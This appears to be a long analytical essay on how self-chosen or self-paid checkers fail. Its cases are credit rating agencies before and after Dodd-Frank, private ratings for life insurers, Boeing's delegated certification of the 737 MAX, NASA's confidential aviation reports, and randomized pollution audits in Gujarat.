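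Congress passed the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act in September 2006, nearly five years after Enron's bankruptcy. Until then, SEC staff had decided by informal letter which agencies' ratings counted for regulatory purposes. Under the Act, agencies that wanted this status had to register, publish their rating methods and performance statistics, disclose their conflicts of interest, and keep written policies for managing those conflicts. The SEC gained the power to inspect agencies and to suspend or cancel their registration.

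Congress also barred the SEC from regulating "the substance of credit ratings or the procedures and methodologies" behind them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a paper that treats rating agencies as a failure of private regulation, cites this limit and the agencies' continued exemption from liability. The limit had a defensible purpose, since a government that could dictate ratings might protect favoured companies or its own debt. But it meant the SEC could do very little about a bad rating, though it could punish an agency for hiding a conflict of interest.

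The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 was also supposed to help new agencies compete with the big three. But borrowers pay for their own ratings, so competition can push agencies to give them favorable ones. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that the quality of Moody's and S&P's ratings fell as Fitch took business from them. The SEC's rules under the Act took effect in June 2007, a few weeks before Moody's downgraded hundreds of mortgage securities in one day.

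### What the agencies missed in mortgages

Banks had pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on each pool in layers. Losses reached the bottom layer first, so the top layers could earn an AAA rating even when many borrowers were poor risks.

The ratings depended on how often the loans would default together. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 loans, 5% of them default in an average year, and its top layer loses money only if more than 25% default. If the loans default independently, the top layer is almost perfectly safe. But if 3% default in nineteen years out of twenty and 43% default in the twentieth, when house prices fall everywhere, the average is still 5% and the top layer loses money once every twenty years.

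The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. Only six private-sector American companies held that rating in early 2010. In 2006 Moody's rated 30 mortgage-related securities AAA every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year. Its revenue from rating complex products like these rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, when it made up 44% of the company's total.

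*When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026), a mathematical preprint, argues that agencies validated their models by checking that they reproduced averages and similar features of past data, and that no such check can establish what happens in the extreme conditions an AAA bond is supposed to survive. An agency whose fees created no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake, though it would have had less to lose by admitting that it didn't know. One S&P analyst wrote to a colleague in 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", so at least some of the people producing the ratings already doubted them.

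### Dodd-Frank and the board that Congress dropped

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, three years after the first mass downgrades. The Act created an Office of Credit Ratings at the SEC and required annual examinations of every registered agency. Agencies had to report each year on their internal controls, disclose their methods, and publish the accuracy of their past ratings. The SEC could suspend or cancel an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings of those securities proved inaccurate, but Congress kept the 2006 ban on the SEC regulating rating methods.

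Two provisions made it easier to sue rating agencies, which had long argued that the First Amendment protected their ratings as opinions. Under the first, investors had to show only that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation. The second made agencies liable as experts, like auditors, if issuers included their ratings in the official documents for a new bond.

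The agencies responded to the second provision by refusing to allow their ratings in those documents. SEC rules required the documents to disclose ratings for asset-backed securities, which are bonds built from pools of loans, so the market for these bonds froze and the SEC suspended the requirement. Because the rules relied on ratings, the agencies could defeat the reform by withholding them.

Dodd-Frank tried to end regulators' reliance on credit ratings by telling federal agencies to remove ratings from their own regulations. The order did not cover insurance, which the states regulate, and state rules still use ratings to set insurers' capital requirements. The SEC did not finish its main rules for rating agencies until August 2014, about seven years after the first mass downgrades. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's $864 million in 2017, to settle government claims over their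 pre-crisis ratings.

The most ambitious proposal would have stopped issuers from choosing which agency first rated their structured securities. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment from Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, to create a board that would choose the agency for each new security's first rating. Investors' representatives would have held a majority on the board. Issuers would still have paid for the ratings and could have bought more from any agency, but an agency could no longer have won the first assignment by being lenient.

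Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors would take an assigned rating as the government's own. The board could have rewarded accurate agencies with more assignments, but accuracy is hard to judge for AAA securities, which default so rarely that a careless agency can look excellent for years. These objections were reasonable, but they applied equally to the agencies' existing reputations.

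House and Senate negotiators replaced the board with a study. They told the SEC to examine the conflict of interest and, if it saw fit, to create a system for assigning ratings, based on the Franken plan unless it found a better one. The SEC reported in December 2012, held a public discussion the following May, and never proposed a rule. So nobody knows how assignment would have worked for bond ratings, although officials in the Indian state of Gujarat have tried assigning pollution auditors.

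### Stricter ratings that told investors less

Dodd-Frank still offers a test of what pressure on rating agencies can achieve while issuers keep paying them. Dimitrov and colleagues compared corporate bond ratings issued between 2006 and the Act's passage with those issued between July 2010 and May 2012. If the new penalties had made agencies more careful, ratings should have become more accurate and investors should have reacted more strongly to rating changes. Alternatively, agencies might have protected themselves by giving lower ratings. An agency risks a lawsuit if it gives a high rating to a company that defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating on a company that survives.

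The evidence favoured the view that the agencies were protecting themselves. After the Act, the odds that a bond was rated junk were 1.19 times higher, other things equal, which would raise a 30% chance to about 34%. The odds of a false warning, meaning a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times higher. The average fall in bond prices after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the average fall in share prices shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%. The bond market's reaction to upgrades did not change.

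The false-warning figure is the weakest of these. Most junk bonds survive any given year, so an agency that lowers its ratings will automatically issue more false warnings. The fall in price reactions is more convincing. If agencies had been downgrading more companies because they had examined them more carefully, investors should have treated a downgrade as more serious news.

Controlling for economic conditions, to test whether the recession could explain the results, made little difference. The effects were larger in industries where Fitch had a small share of the market, and where Moody's and S&P therefore had more to lose from a damaged reputation. The study covers only corporate bonds, though, and warns that its findings may not apply to the structured products that caused the crisis. Its data also end two years before the SEC finished its rules.

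Other research is more favorable to the Act. *The Game Changer* (2021) reports that rating shopping fell after Dodd-Frank, as companies on the border between investment grade and junk became less likely to buy a third rating, usually from Fitch, to support a new bond. But Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that after the Act, companies with low ratings, which had the most to fear from another downgrade, borrowed and invested less than similar companies with no rating.

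On balance, the stricter corporate ratings were less informative. The agencies still followed their own incentives, which now included avoiding lawsuits as well as earning fees.

### Private ratings for insurers

Life insurers must hold capital in proportion to the risk of their investments. State regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), judge that risk mostly by credit ratings. Until 2021 they sorted bonds into six categories, and an A− bond required no more capital than an AAA bond. Insurers responded by buying the riskiest bonds in each category. The NAIC then moved to twenty categories. Before adjustments for diversification, the capital required for $100 million of A− bonds rose from $390,000 to $1.02 million, while the requirement for the same amount of AAA bonds fell to $160,000.

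Each rating notch now had more effect on insurers' capital charges, and insurers turned to private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to the paying party and to regulators who ask for them. In *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found that private ratings covered about 5% of insurers' bonds in late 2020 and 10.4% four years later, and that the insurers whose charges rose most shifted furthest towards them. Among bonds issued by the same company in the same quarter, they found that privately rated ones carried capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower. Correcting for this difference removed about half of the reform's apparent reduction in risk.

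In *Market Knows Best* (2026), Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, measured the inflation more directly. Privately rated bonds pay investors more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, but part of the extra return compensates for the difficulty of selling them, so they looked at how often the bonds defaulted. The default record implied that private ratings were about one notch too high overall, and three notches too high among investment-grade bonds.

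Researchers at Columbia Business School estimated the gap at two to three notches. According to the Royal Gazette, their study found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated assets with the same grade, although the loss rates were below 1%. Both groups studied American life insurers during mostly calm years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent tests would provide.

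In October 2025, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published a related warning in *The transformation of the life insurance industry*. Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues (2025) wrote that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking private ratings and makes it easier to shop for a good one, and that smaller agencies may have commercial reasons to give one. They said this can lead to inflated ratings, a milder claim than some press reports of the warning made. Private ratings covered 23% of the investments of insurers linked to private equity firms and 8% at other insurers. The paper gives the researchers' own views, which are not necessarily those of the BIS.

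The agencies dispute the size of the problem more than its existence. Rosanes's *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* reports Kroll Bond Rating Agency's (KBRA) reply that the Columbia researchers had used accounting write-downs instead of the usual measures, defaults or expected losses, and had inferred the inflation without observing it. Drexler and Polacek did use defaults, so the first objection doesn't apply to their result. KBRA has a stronger case on scale. The Columbia researchers estimate that accurate ratings would require about $4.5 billion more capital, which is roughly 0.6% of the industry's total of about $753 billion, as given in KBRA's *Private Credit*. The shortfall would matter more at the insurers that rely most on private ratings, and in a recession.

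In *Insurers and private credit*, S&P's insurance analyst Carmi Margalit told Gilmore that an A-rated private placement carries no more fundamental credit risk than an A-rated bond, and that S&P makes its own assessment when it doubts another agency's rating. The first claim assumes that the A rating is correct, which is the point in dispute. Others in the industry told Gilmore that small agencies cover niches the big ones neglect. This is plausible, but the small agencies could still be inflating their ratings.

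### Egan-Jones and the insurance regulators

Egan-Jones, the small agency that had warned about Enron, rated more than 3,000 private deals in 2025 with about 20 analysts, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability*. That is about three a week for each analyst. In November 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* reported that the SEC was investigating whether the firm or its executives had let commercial interests influence ratings. The report relied on unnamed sources, and an investigation does not establish wrongdoing.

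In 2013 the SEC cancelled Egan-Jones's right to issue officially recognized ratings of asset-backed and government securities, and the firm applied to regain it in October 2025. In March 2026 the SEC separately refused to exempt the firm from a rule that bars an agency from rating any client that supplies 10% or more of its net revenue. The rule at least addresses dependence directly, but its reach is limited, since Arthur Andersen's fees from Enron would have fallen well below that threshold.

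On August 12, 2026 the SEC rejected Egan-Jones's application. It had already questioned whether the firm had the money and management "to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". Egan-Jones said it expected to resolve the concerns, and it points to a record of public ratings close to those of the major agencies. The decision did not affect its existing registrations for companies, banks and insurers, or its recognition by the NAIC. Refusing a new licence takes less proof than cancelling an existing one, but the firm can still supply the ratings insurers use to set their capital, the business that worries regulators most.

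In 2024 the NAIC published a study that found smaller agencies' private ratings were notably higher on average than the scores of its own valuation office, according to a press report reproduced by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. The NAIC withdrew the study in May 2025 amid a dispute among the agencies, as Gschossmann and colleagues note. KBRA accused Fitch of promoting the study to win market share. Fitch did stand to gain from the study at KBRA's expense, but the withdrawal also deprived the public of the regulator's own evidence.

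But the NAIC has also tightened its rules. Since 2022 insurers have had to submit the reasoning behind each private rating, and since 2024 a bond without that reasoning has counted as roughly CCC. From January 2026 regulators can challenge a rating they think unreasonable, using evidence such as the bond's yield and the ratings of similar bonds.

Insurers' use of private ratings complicates the case against having issuers pay for ratings. Drexler and Polacek point out that investors pay for these private ratings, and that earlier research had found investor-paid ratings more conservative. But insurers benefit from high ratings, which lower the capital they need. Having investors pay instead of borrowers would therefore restore little independence when the investors also gain from leniency. The Franken board would have addressed the choice of agency, and removing ratings from the capital rules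 would have addressed the investors' motive. Congress dropped the board and could require only federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules.

A challenge from the NAIC comes closer to an independent check, because insurers can't shop for a friendlier valuation office. But Rosanes reports that the office can override a rating only if it differs from the office's own analysis by more than three notches. The researchers estimate typical inflation at one to three notches, so most of the inflated ratings they describe would stand.

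## Aircraft certification after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

An American airliner needs two approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety. A type certificate approves the design. An airworthiness certificate, which each new aircraft needs before an airline can use it, confirms that the aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly.

Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. They did so for the 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the aircraft crashed within five months. The conflict of interest differs from the one in auditing and credit rating, because Boeing can't switch to a friendlier regulator or threaten to stop paying the FAA.

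### Boeing employees as the FAA's representatives

Congress lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than fifty years. Regulators in other countries do the same. The engineers who best understand a new system usually work for the company that designed it, and the FAA could never hire enough engineers to repeat all their work.

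The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, describes how the FAA's delegation of certification work changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers inside a company, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, which authorizes whole companies. Boeing then chose its own representatives, and Boeing managers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. This saved the specialists from answering many routine questions, but a representative with a concern would usually raise it with Boeing first.

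Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 of these representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 to 45 staff, including about two dozen engineers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA intended to delegate routine work and keep anything new or dangerous. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. An international panel that reviewed the certification for the FAA found that the agency had at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on the software involved in the crashes, but later delegated that to Boeing too.

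The FAA already had reason to doubt Boeing's safety assessments. In January 2013 it grounded the Boeing 787 after lithium batteries ignited on two aircraft. Nobody died, and the grounding ended after three and a half months, once Boeing had enclosed the battery in a metal box. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded that Boeing's assessment had ignored the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed the omission. The FAA nevertheless went on delegating more of the MAX's certification to Boeing. In February 2017, three unions representing FAA staff warned that trusting a company to judge itself correctly when that would hurt it financially "contradicts human nature". Their warning was sound, although the unions stood to gain from more work for FAA engineers.

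### What Boeing knew about MCAS

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The MAX has two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

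Boeing had a large financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on that contract alone.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. In June 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed with the plan.

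Another representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016 Boeing gave the software more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal did not know about the redesign until after the first crash. That June, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and bad sensor readings. Boeing colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

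Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's language is often harsh, but its account of MCAS draws mainly on Boeing's own emails and test records. The committee acknowledged that not every failure to inform the FAA broke the agency's rules. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, but Boeing had no obligation to report it. The feedback channel could therefore fail even when the people in it followed the rules. Boeing's engineers had identified both faults that later proved fatal, but the FAA had arranged certification so that it could approve the aircraft without hearing from those engineers.

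### From the first crash to the second

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the tail controls. They landed safely, but the captain's entry in the maintenance log did not mention the switches. The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft, and MCAS forced its nose down more than 20 times. It crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

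Boeing and the FAA issued instructions to pilots on November 6 and 7. The instructions explained what to do if the nose kept dropping but did not mention MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from its draft. Boeing told airlines about MCAS on November 10, after they asked about it.

The FAA completed a risk analysis on December 3, according to FlightGlobal. The agency estimated that if MCAS was left unchanged, the MAX would have 15.4 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet (about 45 years, with an expected 4,800 aircraft). The committee estimated that these accidents would probably kill more than 2,900 people. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said he knew of no other certified airliner with such an analysis, and that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted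 ten or fewer.

The FAA left the MAX in service while Boeing rewrote the software. Aerospace America reports that Stephen Dickson, who became head of the agency in 2019, later said officials had believed the emergency instructions were sufficient. The FAA also repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

Its own numbers made waiting look tolerable. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 45 years, the fleet would accumulate 216,000 aircraft-years, and 15.4 accidents would mean one in every 14,000. Only about 300 MAXs were flying that winter, so the four months after the FAA's instructions amounted to roughly 100 aircraft-years. On those figures the chance of another crash in that time was about 1 in 140. (Airlines would not have all 4,800 aircraft at once, so the true chance implied by the estimate was somewhat higher, perhaps 1 in 50.)

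AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA based the estimate on the assumption that 99 of 100 crews would follow its instructions and react successfully within ten seconds. Boeing's test pilot had taken longer, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. The agency therefore apparently assessed the danger after a crash without the most relevant evidence. A captured channel can distort the response to a failure as well as the judgment before it.

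There were other warnings. In December, Boeing told the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analysis after strengthening MCAS in 2016. The FAA did not consider this a breach of its rules. In January, Boeing proposed that pilots learn about MCAS from printed material alone. The FAA replied on March 1, 2019 that this might not be enough and that Boeing was proceeding "at risk".

Nine days later, another bad sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Nairobi. The aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators in China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13.

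A second crash so soon could have been bad luck, but the assumption about pilots was probably wrong. MCAS misfired on at least three flights. Two crews lost control, and the third had an extra pilot to help. The case is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a limited failure will prompt action before a worse one. The Lion Air crash was a very public warning, and the FAA had itself forecast more crashes, yet regulators grounded the aircraft only after another 157 people died.

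### What the 2020 act changed

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only once for each event, and pilots must train in a simulator. In December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a large spending bill, which President Trump signed on December 27, 26 months after the Lion Air crash.

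The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it can delegate approval of a critical new design feature. It must also approve each company representative individually, and representatives can contact FAA specialists directly. Supervisors who interfere with a representative's work face fines. Airliner manufacturers must run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks before they cause accidents.

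These provisions fit what went wrong with MCAS unusually well. A Boeing employee who learns that a test pilot needed ten seconds to recover now has a clear way to tell the FAA, and the company has a legal duty to report the software. But Congress kept delegation, which left Boeing in control of its representatives' pay and careers. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had reorganized to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings.

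Congress also relaxed one requirement almost as soon as it came due. The House committee had noted that the 737 was the only Boeing airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, which shows pilots the most urgent fault first. Boeing had persuaded the FAA that fitting one to the MAX would cost too much. The 2020 act barred the FAA from approving new airliners without such a system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX by then, so Congress exempted them. In exchange, it required all MAXs, existing and new, to have a better check on the angle-of-attack reading and a way to silence false warnings.

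Pilots may have gained from this bargain, since it also covered aircraft that the original deadline would not have affected. The FAA (2026) approved one of the two versions, the MAX-7, in August 2026, and its conditions included changes to the flight-control software, the alerts and the engine anti-ice system. It also said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on novel and safety-critical features. The approval took almost ten years, which suggests that the FAA's review had become much more demanding.

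### The door plug and the return of Boeing's authority

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. The crew landed with all 177 people alive. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the plug to repair rivets, had not recorded the removal, and had put the plug back without the four bolts that hold it in place. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight, and also faulted the FAA for not ensuring that Boeing fixed repeated problems of this kind.

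The 2020 act mainly concerned design approval, but the missing bolts were a manufacturing fault. Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory that built the MAX, had warned Boeing in June 2018 that schedule pressure there was endangering safety. The House committee took his testimony and published his emails, but most of the law that followed dealt with the failures behind MCAS.

An earlier attempt to improve Boeing's factories had also fallen short. In 2015 the company settled 13 FAA enforcement cases, many of them about manufacturing faults, by paying $12 million and promising better quality control. It faced up to $24 million in further penalties if it broke the promise. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed them. The committee noted that Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period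 of the violations.

After the door-plug failure, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAXs a month, a stronger penalty because it cut directly into sales. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, after what it called extensive reviews of the production lines. *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (Yamat and Funk, 2025) reports that a strike and the investigations kept output well below the cap during 2024. The FAA also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations around the time of the accident.

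Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes Boeing's loss of authority to issue airworthiness certificates as part of this crackdown, but the FAA gives earlier dates. The agency stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. Boeing kept its wider ODA authority throughout, including the power to approve design work on the FAA's behalf.

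The FAA, not Boeing, was certifying each new MAX when the Alaska aircraft left the factory. A government employee's final inspection did not find that bolts were missing behind an interior wall. Restoring independence at the last step of production does little to catch faults that are already hidden.

The FAA's reasons for returning the authority are stronger than they first appear. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates on alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical assembly stages and check that Boeing's mechanics could report problems without fear of retribution. The FAA (2026) gave Boeing full authority for both aircraft from July 20, 2026, saying inspectors had seen "comparable production quality findings" over eight months, whoever issued the certificates.

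Alternating weeks is a sensible way to compare two certifiers, and few regulators test their decisions this carefully. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results and had a lot to gain from a good one. The comparison shows that Boeing's representatives can match the FAA while the FAA watches closely, but not how they will behave in five years, with more aircraft to deliver and a less attentive regulator. KPMG's audit inspection results also improved dramatically while the firm knew which files the inspectors would open.

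Good Morning America reports that critics of delegation raised a more basic objection after the crashes, which was that delegation had created the conflict of interest. Dickson conceded that the system needed improvement but denied that it was broken. On the critics' view, a good record under supervision is no reason to return the authority, because Boeing still pays its representatives. Their objection is stronger for design approval, where a mistake affects every aircraft, than for the final certificate. If the FAA does move its inspectors to earlier stages of assembly, letting Boeing issue the certificates again could make flying safer.

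### The long fall in passenger deaths

The optimists' best evidence is how safe flying has become. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world would die on it.

| Period | Passenger deaths |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
| 2008–2017 | 1 per 7.9 million boardings |
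| 2018–2022 | 1 per 13.7 million boardings |

Flying was about 39 times safer in the last period than in the first, even though the last period includes both MAX crashes. The risk roughly halved every decade. Better engines, navigation and training contributed. So did a long-standing practice of investigating accidents in public and applying the lessons to every airline, which has no counterpart in auditing or credit rating.

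The improvement may have slowed since. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. That June an Air India 787 crashed in Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board. Airlines carried about five billion passengers in 2025, so those two crashes alone amount to about one death on an airliner per 16 million passengers. The year was probably no safer than the average for 2018–2022, though one year is weak evidence of a trend.

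A good overall safety record can also hide a problem in one part of the system. In the two decades before the MAX crashes, deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95%, and the FAA advertised the figure two months before the Lion Air crash. The House committee believed this success had made the FAA and Boeing complacent. They had assumed that following the certification rules made an aircraft safe, because for a long time aircraft that met the rules had been safe.

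### NASA's confidential reports

Part of aviation's success comes from learning about mistakes that hurt nobody. Since 1976, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected about two million confidential accounts of errors and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Its analysts alert the FAA and airlines to urgent hazards and publish reports, without names, in a database that anyone can search.

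This system also followed a crash. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no good way to pass the warning to TWA.

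The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975 and promised limited immunity to those who used it. But pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to run the program, since NASA knew aviation well and had no power to punish anyone. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. The FAA agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, and it usually waives penalties for someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

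Reporters therefore lose little by being honest, and often gain some protection. Boeing's representatives had nearly the opposite incentives. They took their concerns about MCAS to colleagues at Boeing, which would pay for any resulting delay. The FAA had a similar problem. In a survey of its safety staff finished in early 2020, 34% of respondents gave fear of retribution as a reason employees did not report safety issues, though only a quarter of the staff responded.

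Collecting reports does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In the months after the Lion Air crash, American pilots sent NASA several complaints about the MAX, including one from a captain who considered the flight manual badly inadequate. Some described the nose dropping unexpectedly with the autopilot on. MCAS probably did not cause these drops, since it worked only in manual flight, but the complaints still showed that pilots did not understand their aircraft. The reporting system also could not have revealed that MCAS relied on a single sensor, because pilots can't report a hazard that the manufacturer has hidden from them.

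The warnings were far more specific near Reagan National Airport. After the 2025 collision, the NTSB reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 that the FAA already had access to. It found more than 15,000 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA closed the helicopter route near the runway only after the collision.

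## Corrections made without a disaster: pollution auditors in Gujarat and a coding benchmark

Auditors, rating agencies and the FAA all had warnings before their disasters, but the people in charge mostly acted afterwards. The SEC tried to act before Enron, but the accounting firms got its 2000 rule weakened. The Indian state of Gujarat is a counterexample to the claim that independence returns only after a disaster. Officials there stopped letting polluting factories choose their own auditors after an experiment measured how false the auditors' reports were.

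### Audits for 10,000 rupees

Gujarat has a large share of India's industry and some of its most polluted rivers. In 1995 farmers sued the state government for letting factory waste and sewage flow into the Kharicut, an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering yearly audits of plants with a high potential to pollute, in addition to inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board oversaw about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them all.

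Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The scheme had safeguards, some stricter than those Congress later chose for American companies. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, each audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and the board could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

The safeguards did little good. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. The three yearly visits, sampling and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported. The board assumed the reports were unreliable and barely used them. Dyestuff manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the audits.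 The court refused, according to TaxGuru, and told the board to make sure the data "does not collect dust in the archives of its office".

By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the audit system produced bad information, and the regulator asked researchers to help design a better one.

### What the re-checks found

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 at random to follow new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

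Under the new rules, a plant had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work properly and make a modest profit. Engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

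Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. Auditors there did not know that anyone might re-check their work, and the board never saw the results. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods, so the comparison showed how inaccurate ordinary audits were.

The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old rules reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% above it. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

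The auditors' reports alone could not have shown whether the readings were accurate, because readings could cluster just below the limit for innocent reasons. Plants might clean up only as much as the law required, or the government might have set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case, the colleges' readings should have clustered in the same place, but they were widely scattered. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor who invents a reading has no reason to make it very low, since one just inside the limit attracts little attention.

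Plants also knew when their auditor was coming and could have run their filters that day, which may explain some of the gap. It can't explain most of it, because plants under the new rules also knew the date, and their auditors' readings were much closer to the colleges'.

Across all pollutants, the colleges found that 56% of readings at plants under the old rules were within the limit, while the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. The new rules cut that excess by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants they were assigned to under the new rules. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones.

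Auditors under the new rules were still not fully honest. They reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

### Cleaner water, mostly from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. But nearly all of the measured improvement was in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

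The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose either. Better information reduced pollution only at the dirtiest plants, where the board was already willing to act on it. When the board's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the figure was under 10%.

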